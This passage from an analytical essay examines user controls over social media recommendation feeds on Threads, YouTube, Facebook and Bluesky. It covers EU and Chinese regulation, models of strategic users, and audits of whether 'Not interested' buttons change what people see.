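On Threads, the first version worked through public posts. People had been jokingly addressing posts to the algorithm, and Meta turned this into a feature in February 2026. A user posts "Dear Algo" followed by a request, and their feed changes for three days. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests asking for more posts about a basketball game while it is being played, or fewer about a television programme the user hasn't caught up on. Other people can repost a request to apply it to their own feeds. Users can look up which of their requests are active, as Social Media Today reported, though this confirms only that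 Threads has accepted a request. Threads rejects some requests, and its head, Connor Hayes, said one common reason was that the person had asked for something the platform doesn't allow or won't recommend, according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*.

A public request is harmless when the subject is basketball, but a person recovering from an eating disorder would have to tell everyone that they wanted fewer posts about dieting. Your Algo, which Threads added on 16 June 2026, avoids this by accepting requests privately, and it lets the user choose whether they last one, three or seven days. These limits suit following a match or avoiding a spoiler, but they fail the fourth test badly for a lasting wish. Someone who wants fewer dieting posts would have to renew even a seven-day request 52 times a year, and would be reminded of the subject each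 time.

YouTube lets viewers create additional feeds by typing a description of what they want to watch. It began testing these custom feeds in November 2025, widened the test in May 2026 and allowed several feeds at once in August (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube enables users to create multiple custom feeds*). YouTube's own example asks for guided meditations of under ten minutes to help the viewer unwind after work. A custom feed appears at the top of the Home page, where only its creator can see it, and the creator can rewrite the description at any time.

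Because the custom feed is separate, the viewer's request doesn't compete with the ordinary ranking for places. But the Home feed is still there, and a viewer who wants to avoid quarrels has to remember to choose the custom one. What they watch in a custom feed also goes into their watch history and may affect the Home feed, so this form of control may not escape the feedback loop. A description expires after 30 days without use, which is more generous than Threads' rule because viewers can keep a feed by continuing to use it.

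As of late October 2026, only signed-in viewers in the US who used YouTube in English could create these feeds. Each viewer could have three, or eight with YouTube Premium, according to Luis Rijo's *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (2026). Three is probably enough for most people, but by offering more to Premium subscribers, YouTube is selling control over ranking. Around the same time, YouTube redesigned its Home page and moved the subscriptions section to the top, according to Jagran's *अपनी भाषा में लिखकर तैयार करें मनपसंद फीड* (2026). This partly meets the wish that Instagram's tool doesn't address.

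Facebook launched its version, also called Your Algorithm, on 13 October 2026, and it was still available only to selected users in early November. People open it from the menu on any post and describe in their own words what they want more or less of in Feed and Reels. According to Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, the system may ask follow-up questions, and Meta promises that recommendations will adapt "within the same session". A quick response makes the second and third tests easier to apply, because a user who asks for fewer quarrels will notice if another appears a minute later. Audits would have to establish whether these tools change feeds as much as the companies suggest.

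### Systems built by researchers

Researchers can build controls without having to protect a company's watch time, but they have to find a platform that will let them in. Bonsai, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, runs on Bluesky because Bluesky gives outside developers access to its posts. Schwarz (2026), in *What happens when social media users take back control?*, describes how it works:

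1. The user describes an ideal feed in plain English, such as funny posts about dogs and news of the football club Arsenal, with nothing distressing or political.
2. A language model suggests accounts, hashtags and existing feeds that might supply such posts, and the user edits the list.
3. The user ranks the subjects in order of preference.
4. The user chooses whether recent, popular or relevant posts should come first, and the system explains what each choice gives up.

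Bonsai differs from the platforms' tools mainly in the second and fourth steps, where users can see where posts will come from and influence the sorting rule. An Instagram user can only supply a topic and see how the feed changes. Bonsai's language model also lets people ask for qualities that keywords can't capture, such as posts that are funny or not depressing.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for an average of 12 days. Most found that they could build feeds with it and enjoyed doing so. Marianne Aubin le Quéré, one of the researchers, said participants felt liberated from the algorithm but sometimes had to put in more mental effort. The study is too small to show how many people would make that effort in exchange for more control. Its participants were also probably much keener to control their feeds than the average person, because they already used a network known for its choice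 of feeds and had volunteered to test a tool for building more. Omar El Malki, the paper's first author, accepts that not everyone is ready to make the effort.

An interview could reduce that effort, because answering a question is often easier than composing a description. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They had a language model question people about their preferences, including which online articles they would like to read, and then predict their judgements of new examples. The answers were often more informative than instructions that people wrote unaided. Participants also reported that the interviews took less effort and that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. A question such as "Do you mind arguments if they are about politics?" may help viewers discover what they think, but it may also suggest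 an answer. The same is true of Facebook's follow-up questions, and Facebook has a financial interest in the reply.

*Alexandria* tested its library of 78 values in a qualitative study of 12 people and a quantitative study of 257, and concluded that users' needs were too varied for a short list of values to cover. But few people will read through 78 values before looking at their feed. A system could instead interview each user to find the handful that matter to them, then show those values as sliders that the user can inspect and change.

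Federated recommendation changes who holds the user's profile. Ordinary platforms store everyone's history and train their models on it, whereas a federated system keeps each person's history on their phone. The phone trains a local copy of the model and sends only the adjustments to a server, which combines them with those from other phones. In principle, a user could inspect their profile, delete last month's arguments from it, or keep separate profiles for work and evenings, without asking the platform.

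The adjustments can still reveal personal details such as a user's age or gender. Hu and Song (2023) proposed a federated system in which each user decides which of these attributes to protect, though protecting them makes the recommendations somewhat worse. They tested it on existing sets of ratings, which shows that offering this choice is technically possible but not whether people would understand it or bother to make it. Holding the profile also doesn't give the user control over the ranking if the company still writes the scoring formula, because the company then still sets w.

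### Independent ranking services

Middleware would take the formula away from the platform as well. It is software from an independent provider that ranks or filters a platform's posts on behalf of its users. A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed it in 2020. The platform would still store and deliver posts, but each user would choose a ranker from a provider such as a consumer group, a newspaper or a small company. The group worried mainly about the political power of a few firms over public debate, which middleware would divide among many. The proposal also affects who sets w, because a service that has to compete for users on the quality of its ranking has a reason to do what they ask.

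Bluesky lets users choose among custom feeds, whose builders can rank posts by any rule they like. When someone opens a custom feed, Bluesky contacts the builder's server, which returns an ordered list of posts, and the app fetches and displays them. A user who dislikes the result can switch to another feed and keep the same account and followers.

The arrangement is harder to copy on Facebook, where many posts are meant only for friends. The lawyer Daphne Keller described the problem in *The Future of Platform Power* (2021). A service has to read posts to rank or filter them, and a user with 300 friends can consent to it reading their own posts but not their friends' posts. About 270,000 people installed the personality quiz behind Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, and through them the app obtained data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never heard of it.

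Each way around the problem has a drawback. If every friend has to agree first, the service will have access to only a fraction of the feed. If it handles only public posts, it can't rank the part of Facebook that most resembles a conversation among friends. Running the ranker on the user's own phone is more promising because the posts don't have to be sent anywhere new, but a phone can't run the largest models, and the user has to trust that the software doesn't send data back to its developer. Bluesky largely avoids the problem because posts there are public.

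Someone also has to pay for judging the posts. Suppose a service has a million users, judges 400 posts a day for each of them with a language model, and pays a hundredth of a cent per judgement. With these invented numbers, the bill is $40,000 a day, or about $15 per user per year. A service can reduce this by judging popular posts once for everybody, which works for criteria such as "rude" but not for "relevant to what I asked for this morning". Human judgement costs far more. Keller points out that many competing services would each have to repeat work that one platform now does once, such as finding people who can assess a rumour in a language that few outsiders read.

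Most people are used to paying nothing, even if fifteen dollars a year sounds affordable. Advertising would give the service the same interest in long sessions that the platform has. A share of the platform's revenue would avoid that problem, but platforms are unlikely to give money voluntarily to a company that helps people watch less. Unless a law requires access, the owners of the largest networks can also shut middleware out at any time. In 2021 Facebook banned the developer Louis Barclay, whose browser extension Unfollow Everything emptied people's feeds by unfollowing all their friends and pages.

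Some critics expect middleware to divide people politically, with each side choosing a ranker that confirms its views. Milli and colleagues' simulation somewhat supports this, because a feed ranked by stated preference mostly left out tweets from the other side. The danger is real, but this is an objection to letting people choose at all, and it would apply equally to letting them choose their newspapers.

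### Legal duties to offer a choice

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to offer some choice over ranking, but it doesn't require middleware. Under Article 27, all but the smallest platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use, why some criteria matter more than others, and what options users have to change them. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control they can easily reach from the feed.

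Article 38 adds a requirement for very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must provide at least one option that isn't based on profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

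The Act is narrow when measured against the four tests. It guarantees users of very large platforms only one choice, a feed without profiling. It doesn't require any platform to accept typed requests or give them a particular weight, and platforms can describe their main criteria in words without including any numbers. The unprofiled feed doesn't have to be appealing either. When TikTok introduced its version in 2023, it replaced personal recommendations with videos that were popular locally and around the world, which could easily mean more quarrels for the late-night viewer.

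China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations, as in the EU, and also to let them select or delete the tags that the system has attached to them. This amounts to a legal right to edit an inferred profile, which people elsewhere can do only if a company such as Instagram chooses to allow it.

The European rules leave open how long a user's choice of feed must last, but a Dutch court has ruled on this. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation, sued Meta over the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Both apps had a feed without profiling, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed when people moved to another section or reopened the app. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that this broke the Act. It held that repeatedly undoing a user's choice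 is a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from what they have decided.

The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach for users in the Netherlands and to preserve their choice. It gave the company two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 per day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta appealed, arguing that the Commission should handle such questions rather than national courts. The ruling is provisional because it came from summary proceedings, and it binds Meta only with respect to Dutch users. Courts in other EU countries can interpret the same articles differently until the EU's Court of Justice rules on them.

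## Whether user control escapes the feedback loop

The Dutch ruling stops Meta from undoing a user's choice of feed, but it leaves open whether the platform can learn anything from that choice that it couldn't learn from its click log. If people only ask for what the feed's earlier recommendations led them to want, a feed that follows their requests is still based on its own output.

### What a request adds to a click log

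Supporters of user control can argue that a user's request is a different kind of evidence from a click. A click is a reaction to one item that the system chose to show. Someone who types "fewer quarrels" is judging the whole feed, usually after some thought, and may be contradicting months of their own behaviour. *PILOT* (2025), which presents a tool for composing feeds, bases its case for stated wishes on this difference.

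As explained earlier, a long run of watched quarrels may not change the odds that a viewer really wants them. Now suppose that 20% of hooked viewers would ask for fewer quarrels, but only 2% of the viewers who want them would. A single request then does what the clicks couldn't:

New odds of wanting = old odds × (2% ÷ 20%) = old odds × 0.1

These percentages are invented. The request can be useful even if it is unreliable, as long as its errors have different causes from the errors in clicks.

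### Wishes that came from the feed

A feed may shape what users ask for as well as what they click on. Agarwal and Brown, in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a user whose choice from a menu depends partly on earlier use of the platform, and typed requests could depend on it too. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, saw signs of this when they tested a browser extension that lets viewers of YouTube Shorts ask for more or less of a subject. Participants rarely planned their requests in advance. Some requests, such as "Malcolm in the Middle", came from clips they had just seen, while others, such as "Champions League", came from their lives outside the app.

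The objection is strongest when the request agrees with the feed. If a viewer has been shown quarrels for months and asks for more, the platform learns little, because either exposure or an original interest could have produced the request. Exposure is much less likely to explain a request for fewer, though the viewer might still be repeating what friends say about phones. User control should therefore be better at correcting an excess than at restoring something missing, since a person whose preferences have adapted to a feed without bread lessons won't think to ask for them. But some people do remember what is missing. One Compass participant, whose feed was mostly classic rock, asked for videos on electric music production and started to get them.

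A menu of inferred topics, such as Instagram's, makes the problem worse because the user is editing a list that the feedback loop produced, and any subject the loop has dropped is missing from it. Deleting an entry is still informative, for the same reason that a request for fewer quarrels is, but leaving one alone isn't, because the user may never have read it. A platform that treated untouched entries as confirmed would be counting its own guesses as the user's stated preferences.

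An empty text box avoids this but takes more effort to use. Compass offered both, and participants added only 18 of their 80 requests directly from the feed, where the extension suggested subjects based on what they had been watching. Most of the other requests probably began as their own ideas.

### Requests that clicks outvote

Even an independent request won't help for long if the ranker keeps learning from clicks as it did before. Suppose the request cuts the odds of showing a quarrel to a tenth of what they were, and the ranker raises those odds by a quarter each time the viewer finishes one. The late-night viewer could undo the request in one evening by finishing eleven quarrels, since 1.25¹¹ is about 11.6, which more than offsets the tenfold cut.

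An obvious response is to treat the request as a standing instruction, which Compass does from outside YouTube. It checks the last 48 hours of the feed. If fewer than 6% of the videos match a request for more of a subject, it searches for that subject, then plays and likes the results in a background tab. This gives YouTube's ranker clicks that match the request. If the feed is slow to change, Compass inserts matching videos itself. It also removes videos that the user has asked to avoid.

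Barua and colleagues gave the full extension to eight people and a simpler version to seven, for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. The simpler version adjusted the feed once after each request, and users had to press a button to repeat the adjustment. Videos that matched what participants had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of the full version's feeds and 20.3% of the simpler version's, and took up 58.7% and 21.0% of watch time, respectively.

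The difference is large for such a small study, but it doesn't show that clicks had been overriding requests. The simpler version's feeds moved closer to people's requests from session to session, and faster than the full version's, though they started much further away. Ten days may be too short for drift to appear. For content that people wanted to avoid, the two versions didn't differ significantly, as expected, since both filtered it out. The method also fills YouTube's records with views of videos that nobody watched, so it would be poorly suited to serving millions of users.

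A participant in the study of *Tasteply* (2026), a prototype that separates lasting tastes from momentary ones, suggested a neater solution, which is still only a proposal. A click would update only the preferences active at the time, in proportion to how much each had contributed to the feed. Clicking on quarrels at midnight would then change the viewer's midnight preferences and leave the rest of the profile unchanged.

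### People who never ask

If few people use the tools, the default ranking still determines what most people see. With the percentages above, 80% of hooked viewers and 98% of those who want quarrels make no request. Not making a request raises the odds that a viewer is really interested by a factor of only about 1.2, so a platform that treats it as consent learns very little about what viewers want.

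Design can change how often people tell a feed what they want. The seven users of the simpler Compass made one revision to their requests in total, and one user forgot that the tool existed. Users of the full version, which put short questions into the feed, averaged 11.5 revisions each and made most of them without leaving the feed. They rated the extension as easy to use as the other group did. But they were paid volunteers, and a company adopting this design would have to be willing to interrupt sessions that earn it money.

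People who never ask might also benefit from those who do, because recommenders learn about each user partly from other users. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, found that 32 of 100 people surveyed had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. In their model, a recommender that has too few ratings keeps only the strongest patterns and loses niche tastes. Mainstream users can prevent this for a niche item by deliberately engaging with it, provided they don't engage so much that the recommender classifies them as niche users.

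A simulation with data from the book site Goodreads supported this. Readers of niche books got better recommendations, and overall accuracy hardly fell. But the simulated campaign enlisted 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, which no real campaign could expect to do. Fedorova and colleagues also point out that such a protest can benefit a platform that values engagement, because the protest consists of extra engagement.

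### Clicking to train the feed

Those campaigners were behaving strategically, meaning they chose what to click for its effect on later recommendations. People do this for their own feeds too. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found that nearly 60% did something to curate their feeds. When asked about a private mode that recorded nothing, 28 said they would use it to watch things they currently avoided or to explore more widely. Their existing logs were therefore an incomplete record of their interests.

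In the model that accompanies the survey, a system first shows a mixture of content and records what each user consumes, then bases its recommendations on that record. Users know this, so they weigh their enjoyment now against the recommendations they will get later. Suppose a viewer likes both bread lessons and popular football clips. Skipping the football means losing 10 units of enjoyment now but raises the chance of a feed full of bread lessons from 60% to 80%. If that feed would give the viewer 100 units more enjoyment than the alternative, skipping adds 20 units later on average. This is more than the 10 units lost, so the viewer skips clips they would have liked.

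People with minority tastes have the most reason to exaggerate them, because watching what everyone enjoys makes them look like everyone else. In one example, they skip mainstream content altogether and watch niche content they don't like, while majority users watch what they enjoy. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are two types of user, each member of the exaggerating group would do at least as well if the others in it behaved sincerely. The exaggeration makes the system overestimate how extreme the group's tastes are. This happens even though the platform in the model has the same goals as its users.

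Haupt and colleagues suggest giving minority tastes extra weight, choosing better content for the first stage, and telling users that watching universally popular content won't affect their recommendations. They also argue that a platform can take explicit feedback at face value, because pressing "see less" doesn't require anyone to give up a video they would enjoy.

That last claim is too optimistic, judging by an experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024). The analysis covered 657 people who used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so only the instructions differed. Before the second session, some participants were told that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest were told nothing new. Separately,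 half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end.

People who thought ratings mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered most. Expecting recommendations led people to rate 3.6 more songs and to skip 3.0 more within the first five seconds. The instructions might have prompted some of these differences, but they can't easily explain why the listening-time group rated fewer songs than people given no such information, since that group's instructions didn't mention ratings. There was weaker evidence that people also adjusted their listening time based on what they had been told.

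About 47% of participants also described strategic behaviour on their own apps, although ChatGPT classified the answers and its totals varied widely between runs. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that most users would not behave strategically, which now looks doubtful. It also predicted that people would have less reason to game a system they could talk to openly, which is still plausible.

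The listener who gave a thumbs-up to the hated song was making a sincere request, but didn't enjoy the song. A platform that treats every like as a sign of enjoyment will misinterpret that thumbs-up, and may even count users' frustration as success. Cen and colleagues warn that a new ranker could get more likes because people are working harder to correct it. Their experiment didn't test whether such efforts improve recommendations.

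### Cutting back to protect an opinion

Some people try to limit what the feed does to them rather than what it shows them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a user who clicks less after noticing that their opinion has moved. Opinions run from −1 to 1. The original opinion is x₀, the recommended content is u, and the opinion changes at each step:

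After a click: new x = αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

Without a click: new x = (αx₀ + βx) ÷ (α + β)

The numbers α and β set how strongly a person's original and current opinions, respectively, influence their next one. In the main numerical example α is 0.25 and β is 0.2, and someone firmly against a proposal (−1) keeps receiving content firmly in favour (1). If they always click, their opinion moves to 0.10 after one step and 0.32 after two, and settles at 0.375. If they then stop clicking, it falls back to −0.39, −0.73 and −0.88 over the next three steps.

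The user values both clicking and keeping their original opinion. If the two count equally and every click is worth 1, always clicking gives a long-run score of about −0.19, while quitting gives zero. Such a user does better by cutting back only when their opinion has drifted beyond a chosen limit, which can give a positive score. A user who cares little about drift gains nothing from cutting back this way.

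The model assumes that people's opinions return to where they started once they stop clicking, and that people remember that starting point. Someone who didn't notice their taste changing would have no reason to react. The formal results also assume that the platform keeps recommending the same thing, so they don't cover a ranker that adapts when the user pulls back.

A follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), adds friends who influence the user whether or not the user clicks. If those friends all held an opinion of 0.375 in the example above, the user would settle at about −0.39 even after giving up the feed. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that when the friends' opinions and the recommendations are both far enough from the user's original view, a user who cuts back after every large drift ends up hardly clicking. This protects the user from the feed's direct influence,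 but the platform loses its evidence about what they would have liked.

### How far ahead a user has to plan

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how much foresight a user needs to steer a system that maximises engagement. As in the two-selves model described earlier, a deliberate self decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive self determines how long the engagement lasts. All users spend longer on tempting items, but some get more value from less tempting ones.

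Let G be the value to such a user of a good item and T the value of a tempting one, with G greater than T. By always accepting what the system offers, the user gets T every time. If the user refuses once, they get nothing at that step, but the system recognises their type and offers good items from then on. Let γ be the weight that the user gives to each item relative to the one before it. Refusing pays if γG is greater than T, which is the same as

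Planning horizon > G ÷ (G − T), where the planning horizon is 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

Users with shorter horizons accept every tempting item, and the system keeps supplying such items. The table sets G at 10. Its last column adds Shirali's remedy, a small button that takes a little effort to press and lets users show disinterest. The figures assume that the effort of pressing it counts as a loss of 1 and that people spend twice as long on tempting items as on good ones.

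| Value of a tempting item (T) | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 items | 1.7 items |
| 8 | 5 items | 3.5 items |
| 9 | 10 items | 6.5 items |
| 9.5 | 20 items | 12.5 items |

The burden is heaviest for users who find tempting items nearly as good as the alternative, although they also lose the least per item by giving in. The button helps because it lets users signal their preferences separately from what they watch. In this example, the system can still infer a viewer's preference correctly if the viewer watches almost half of the quarrels offered but presses the button each time. The button works better when it takes less effort to use, which is a reason not to hide "Not Interested" behind a long press.

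These horizons apply to users whose tastes are in the minority. When enough users share a taste for the good items and are known to be willing to skip the tempting ones, the system offers good items from the start, so nobody has to sacrifice anything.

Other assumptions probably lead the model to understate the burden. Users in the model know what each item is worth to them, and the system knows how each type of user behaves and responds perfectly. If a slower system needed three refusals instead of one, the same arithmetic would raise the number of items in the second row from five to about 14. The model also gives the deliberate self full control over whether to engage, which is doubtful when the next video starts automatically. A platform might also give the button little weight.

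### Conditions for independent evidence

A request is most likely to supply independent evidence if it persists until the user withdraws it and clicks can't override it. Compass provides some support for persistence, at least over ten days and when users ask for more of something. It would also make sense to store requests separately from reactions, so that a thumbs-up meant as an instruction isn't counted as a sign of enjoyment. This is an inference from the results of Cen and colleagues, who did not test whether separate records help.

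The platform should ask an open question before it shows any inferred topics, and it should ask in the feed instead of waiting for people to find a settings page. Compass supports asking in the feed. The benefit of asking the open question first is an inference, but the platform could easily test it by showing the inferred topics first to a random half of users and comparing what the two halves ask for.

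People also need to see items that a feed based on their history would never show them. A platform could fill a few places at random and record the responses separately. De Pasquale and colleagues recommend this kind of exploration where a system is uncertain about a user. Random items might lead people to make better requests, but this is an inference. Even a little randomness may not be safe, since it sped up the drift of interests in one of the simulations described earlier.

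Finally, the platform could ask again after a break. If someone requests more quarrels, it could later withhold them for a few weeks and repeat the question before showing any more. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's first model, three steps without clicking undo most of the feed's influence, so the second answer would be closer to the person's original view. Data from real users would be needed to establish whether tastes recover like that and how long the break would have to be. Users might reasonably object to losing something they had just asked for, so the break should be optional.

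## Whether feed controls change what people see

A request to see less of something helps only if the platform acts on it, which a user can't easily check. Someone who taps "Not Interested" on a quarrel in their feed and sees two more that evening can't tell whether the tap had any effect, because without it there might have been five. To find out, a researcher needs to compare that feed with one that is the same except for the tap.

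In a sock-puppet audit, researchers can give several scripted accounts the same history, have only some of them use a feed control, and compare what the accounts are shown. This measures what the control can do when someone uses it with perfect consistency. Crowdsourced audits instead rely on human volunteers, so they measure its effect for people who use it now and then and otherwise watch what they like. According to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), most audits of either kind have been limited to a few platforms, Western countries and English-language content, often with oversimplified users.

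### Cloned accounts on TikTok

The most tightly controlled test is the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues. Two new accounts that behave alike can still get different feeds, because TikTok's recommendations are partly random and each early video affects the next ones. The researchers therefore cloned accounts. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about what one account had watched and skipped, altered them to appear to come from a new account, and resent them. This gave the new account the same viewing history without playing any videos on it.

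To check the method, the researchers cloned a cooking account four times and fetched the next 200 videos for each clone without reporting any views. The clones' feeds contained about as much cooking content as the original's, and far more than the feeds of three accounts with no history.

The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. In the first phase of a run, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos in the For You feed. It watched every video on the topic and skipped the rest within two seconds. Cooking and betting each made up 44.5% of those 200 videos, and fitness made up 38%. For accounts that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed and the other two topics 1.5% each.

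The second phase tested whether clones of the account could remove the topic from their feeds over another 200 videos. Some clones skipped everything, while others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". A smaller test, on cooking alone, added clones that kept watching the topic. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for those clones, 16% for clones that skipped it, and 4.75% for clones that marked it "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from cooking's share of the feed for an account with no known interests.

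The button worked even though the accounts had just watched the videos they rejected. So on TikTok, a tap on the button seems to outweigh the view before it, at least when a tap follows every view. In ten of the fifteen full runs, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. In the other five, there was no significant difference.

### What counts as a relapse

The third phase tested whether the effect lasts. One clone of each kind went back to watching videos on the topic, while its twin kept rejecting them. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if the clone that resumed watching receives significantly more videos on the topic than its twin, at the 99% confidence level.

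| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The definition of relapse compares an account with its twin, not with its own past. If the twin saw 10 cooking videos out of 200, the other account would have to see about 25 to count as having relapsed. A relapse therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the topic took over the feed again, and a run without a relapse may still have included a smaller return of the topic.

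"Relapse" also implies that the return is a fault, though a person who starts watching cooking videos again may want them back, and a feed that didn't respond would keep applying an old preference. For someone who has given up betting, the same responsiveness means one bad evening could undo a long effort. TikTok can't distinguish these two people by what they watch.

Across all three topics, there were 11 relapses in the fifteen runs that used skipping and 5 in the fifteen that used the button. With so few runs, the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Betting may have returned less often because TikTok has less of it, which gave the accounts fewer chances to start watching again. TikTok also has rules that limit gambling content.

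The scripts behaved far more consistently than people do. They rejected every video they identified as being on the topic, and they never showed interest in a new topic that might have crowded it out. They also missed some videos, because the language model that sorted them failed to identify about a fifth of the cooking ones in a check against human judges. The real shares of cooking were therefore probably somewhat higher than those measured.

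### Two verdicts on YouTube's buttons

Two older studies of YouTube reached very different conclusions about its controls. They describe the site as it was in late 2021 and 2022, so they are better evidence about how to test controls than about what YouTube's controls do now.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) used 139 scripted accounts. Each watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, atheism that attacks religion, left-wing politics or right-wing politics. The topic then made up 20% to 37% of the first ten recommendations on the home page. Next, each account tried to remove the topic by repeating one method 40 times.

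"Not interested" worked best, cutting the topic's share of the home page by 88% on average. For the atheist videos, the share fell from 42% to 2%. "Don't recommend channel" almost completely removed the channels the scripts used it on, but other channels on the same topic remained or took their place, so the topic's overall share fell by 49%. These figures are noisy because each combination of topic and method produced only 50 home-page recommendations at each stage. Among accounts that only refreshed the page, the topic's share rose by about a third, which was not statistically significant.

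None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a video that is playing. Liu, Wu and Resnick suspect that these depend mostly on the video itself. If so, someone who opens a video of a quarrel will see more like it in those recommendations, whatever feedback they have given on the home page.

The other study, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), had much more discouraging results. In this experiment by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, volunteers installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. The extension randomly assigned them to groups that determined what the button did in the background. For four groups it sent YouTube one of the site's own signals, such as "Not interested", and for a comparison group it sent nothing. Research assistants then compared rejected videos with later recommendations to judge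 whether they were too similar, and a model trained on their judgements rated the pairs they had no time for.

The table shows the results side by side. Its last two columns come from a survey of American adults that Liu, Wu and Resnick ran alongside their audit. They recruited 300 people, kept the 274 who passed their attention checks, and weighted the answers by age and gender.

| Button | Cut in topic on home page, scripts | Similar videos prevented, volunteers | Adults who knew of it | Users' rating out of 5 |
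|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 88% | 11% | 56% | 3.4 |
| Remove from watch history | 77% | 29% | 51% | 3.8 |
| Don't recommend channel | 49% | 43% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Dislike | 30% to 45% | 12% | 94% | 2.5 |

"Dislike" has two values, one for disliking a new recommendation and one for disliking a video the account had already watched. Mozilla calculated its percentages from pairs of videos at high risk of being too similar, so they show how the buttons compare but not how often bad recommendations occur.

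The survey respondents ranked the buttons in almost the same order as in Mozilla's experiment. Liu, Wu and Resnick note that this conflicts with their scripted audit, in which the button that respondents ranked third worked best. But the respondents who rated the buttons had used them, and may have been describing their own results quite accurately.

### Why scripts and people got different results

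Much of the gap probably comes from how often people used the buttons. In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which ran for nearly seven months, 6,147 volunteers rejected 30,314 videos, or about five each. The scripts, by comparison, could press a button 40 times in a row.

The scripts also stopped watching the topic, while the volunteers may have gone on watching videos like the ones they rejected. Mozilla acknowledges that such behaviour could justify some of the later recommendations. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem. If volunteers kept watching such videos, the experiment tested each button while their clicks signalled the opposite preference, as the late-night viewer's do. Volunteers in every group could also use YouTube's own buttons, as Liu, Wu and Resnick point out, which would have made the comparison group more like the others and hidden some of the effect.

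Mozilla also set a stricter standard. It counted any similar recommendation as a failure, however much later it appeared, whereas Liu, Wu and Resnick measured a topic's share of the home page right after the scripts finished. In one of Mozilla's examples, a volunteer rejected a Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau and later received a clip by the same presenter about transgender people. Whether that is a failure depends on what the volunteer disliked about the first clip, which a single tap can't express.

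Even a real reduction can be hard to notice. *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla's chapter on the experiment, reports that about 23 of every 1,000 later recommendations in the comparison group were too similar to a rejected video. The best button's 43% cut would leave about 13, and a person who had asked for none could easily conclude that the button did nothing. One volunteer removed a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough and damaged her bones, and was still getting medical disaster stories in the same style three months later.

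Kaplan and colleagues also caution that a statistically significant change in their audit can still fall well short of what users expect. The scripts are better evidence that a persistent user could clear a topic from the home page. Mozilla's experiment is more informative about ordinary use, although people who install an extension called RegretsReporter were probably unhappier with YouTube than most. Mozilla calls the effect "meager", which is fair for "Not interested" and "Dislike" but seems harsh for "Don't recommend channel", which prevented more than 40% of similar videos from being recommended.

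### Buttons that people don't know about or don't press

The main obstacle to using effective buttons seems to be that people don't know about them. In the survey, 44% had never heard of "Not interested", while nearly everyone knew about "Dislike", the button that users rated lowest. Among people who knew of a button and had received recommendations they didn't want, 83% had used "Not interested" to deal with them and 81% had used "Don't recommend channel", but only 38% had used "Dislike". If people with unwanted recommendations are no better informed than everyone else, about 46% of them have tried "Not interested" (56% × 83%) and about 28% have tried "Don't recommend channel".

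People give more feedback when the control is in plain sight. YouTube's feedback methods took at least two clicks from a recommendation, and Mozilla's button took one. Volunteers with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for a group without it. People varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. It became significant, at 50 compared with 23, when Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times. Excluding the heaviest users is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but the result is a little less convincing than a significant difference in the full sample would be. Mozilla found no sign that the button made people watch less, which removes one reason for hiding it.

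Roughly 19,000 volunteers, in five of the six groups, had the button, but only about a third of them ever pressed it. These volunteers had chosen to install software to study unwanted recommendations, so the share among ordinary users would probably be lower.

### Controls that nobody outside has tested

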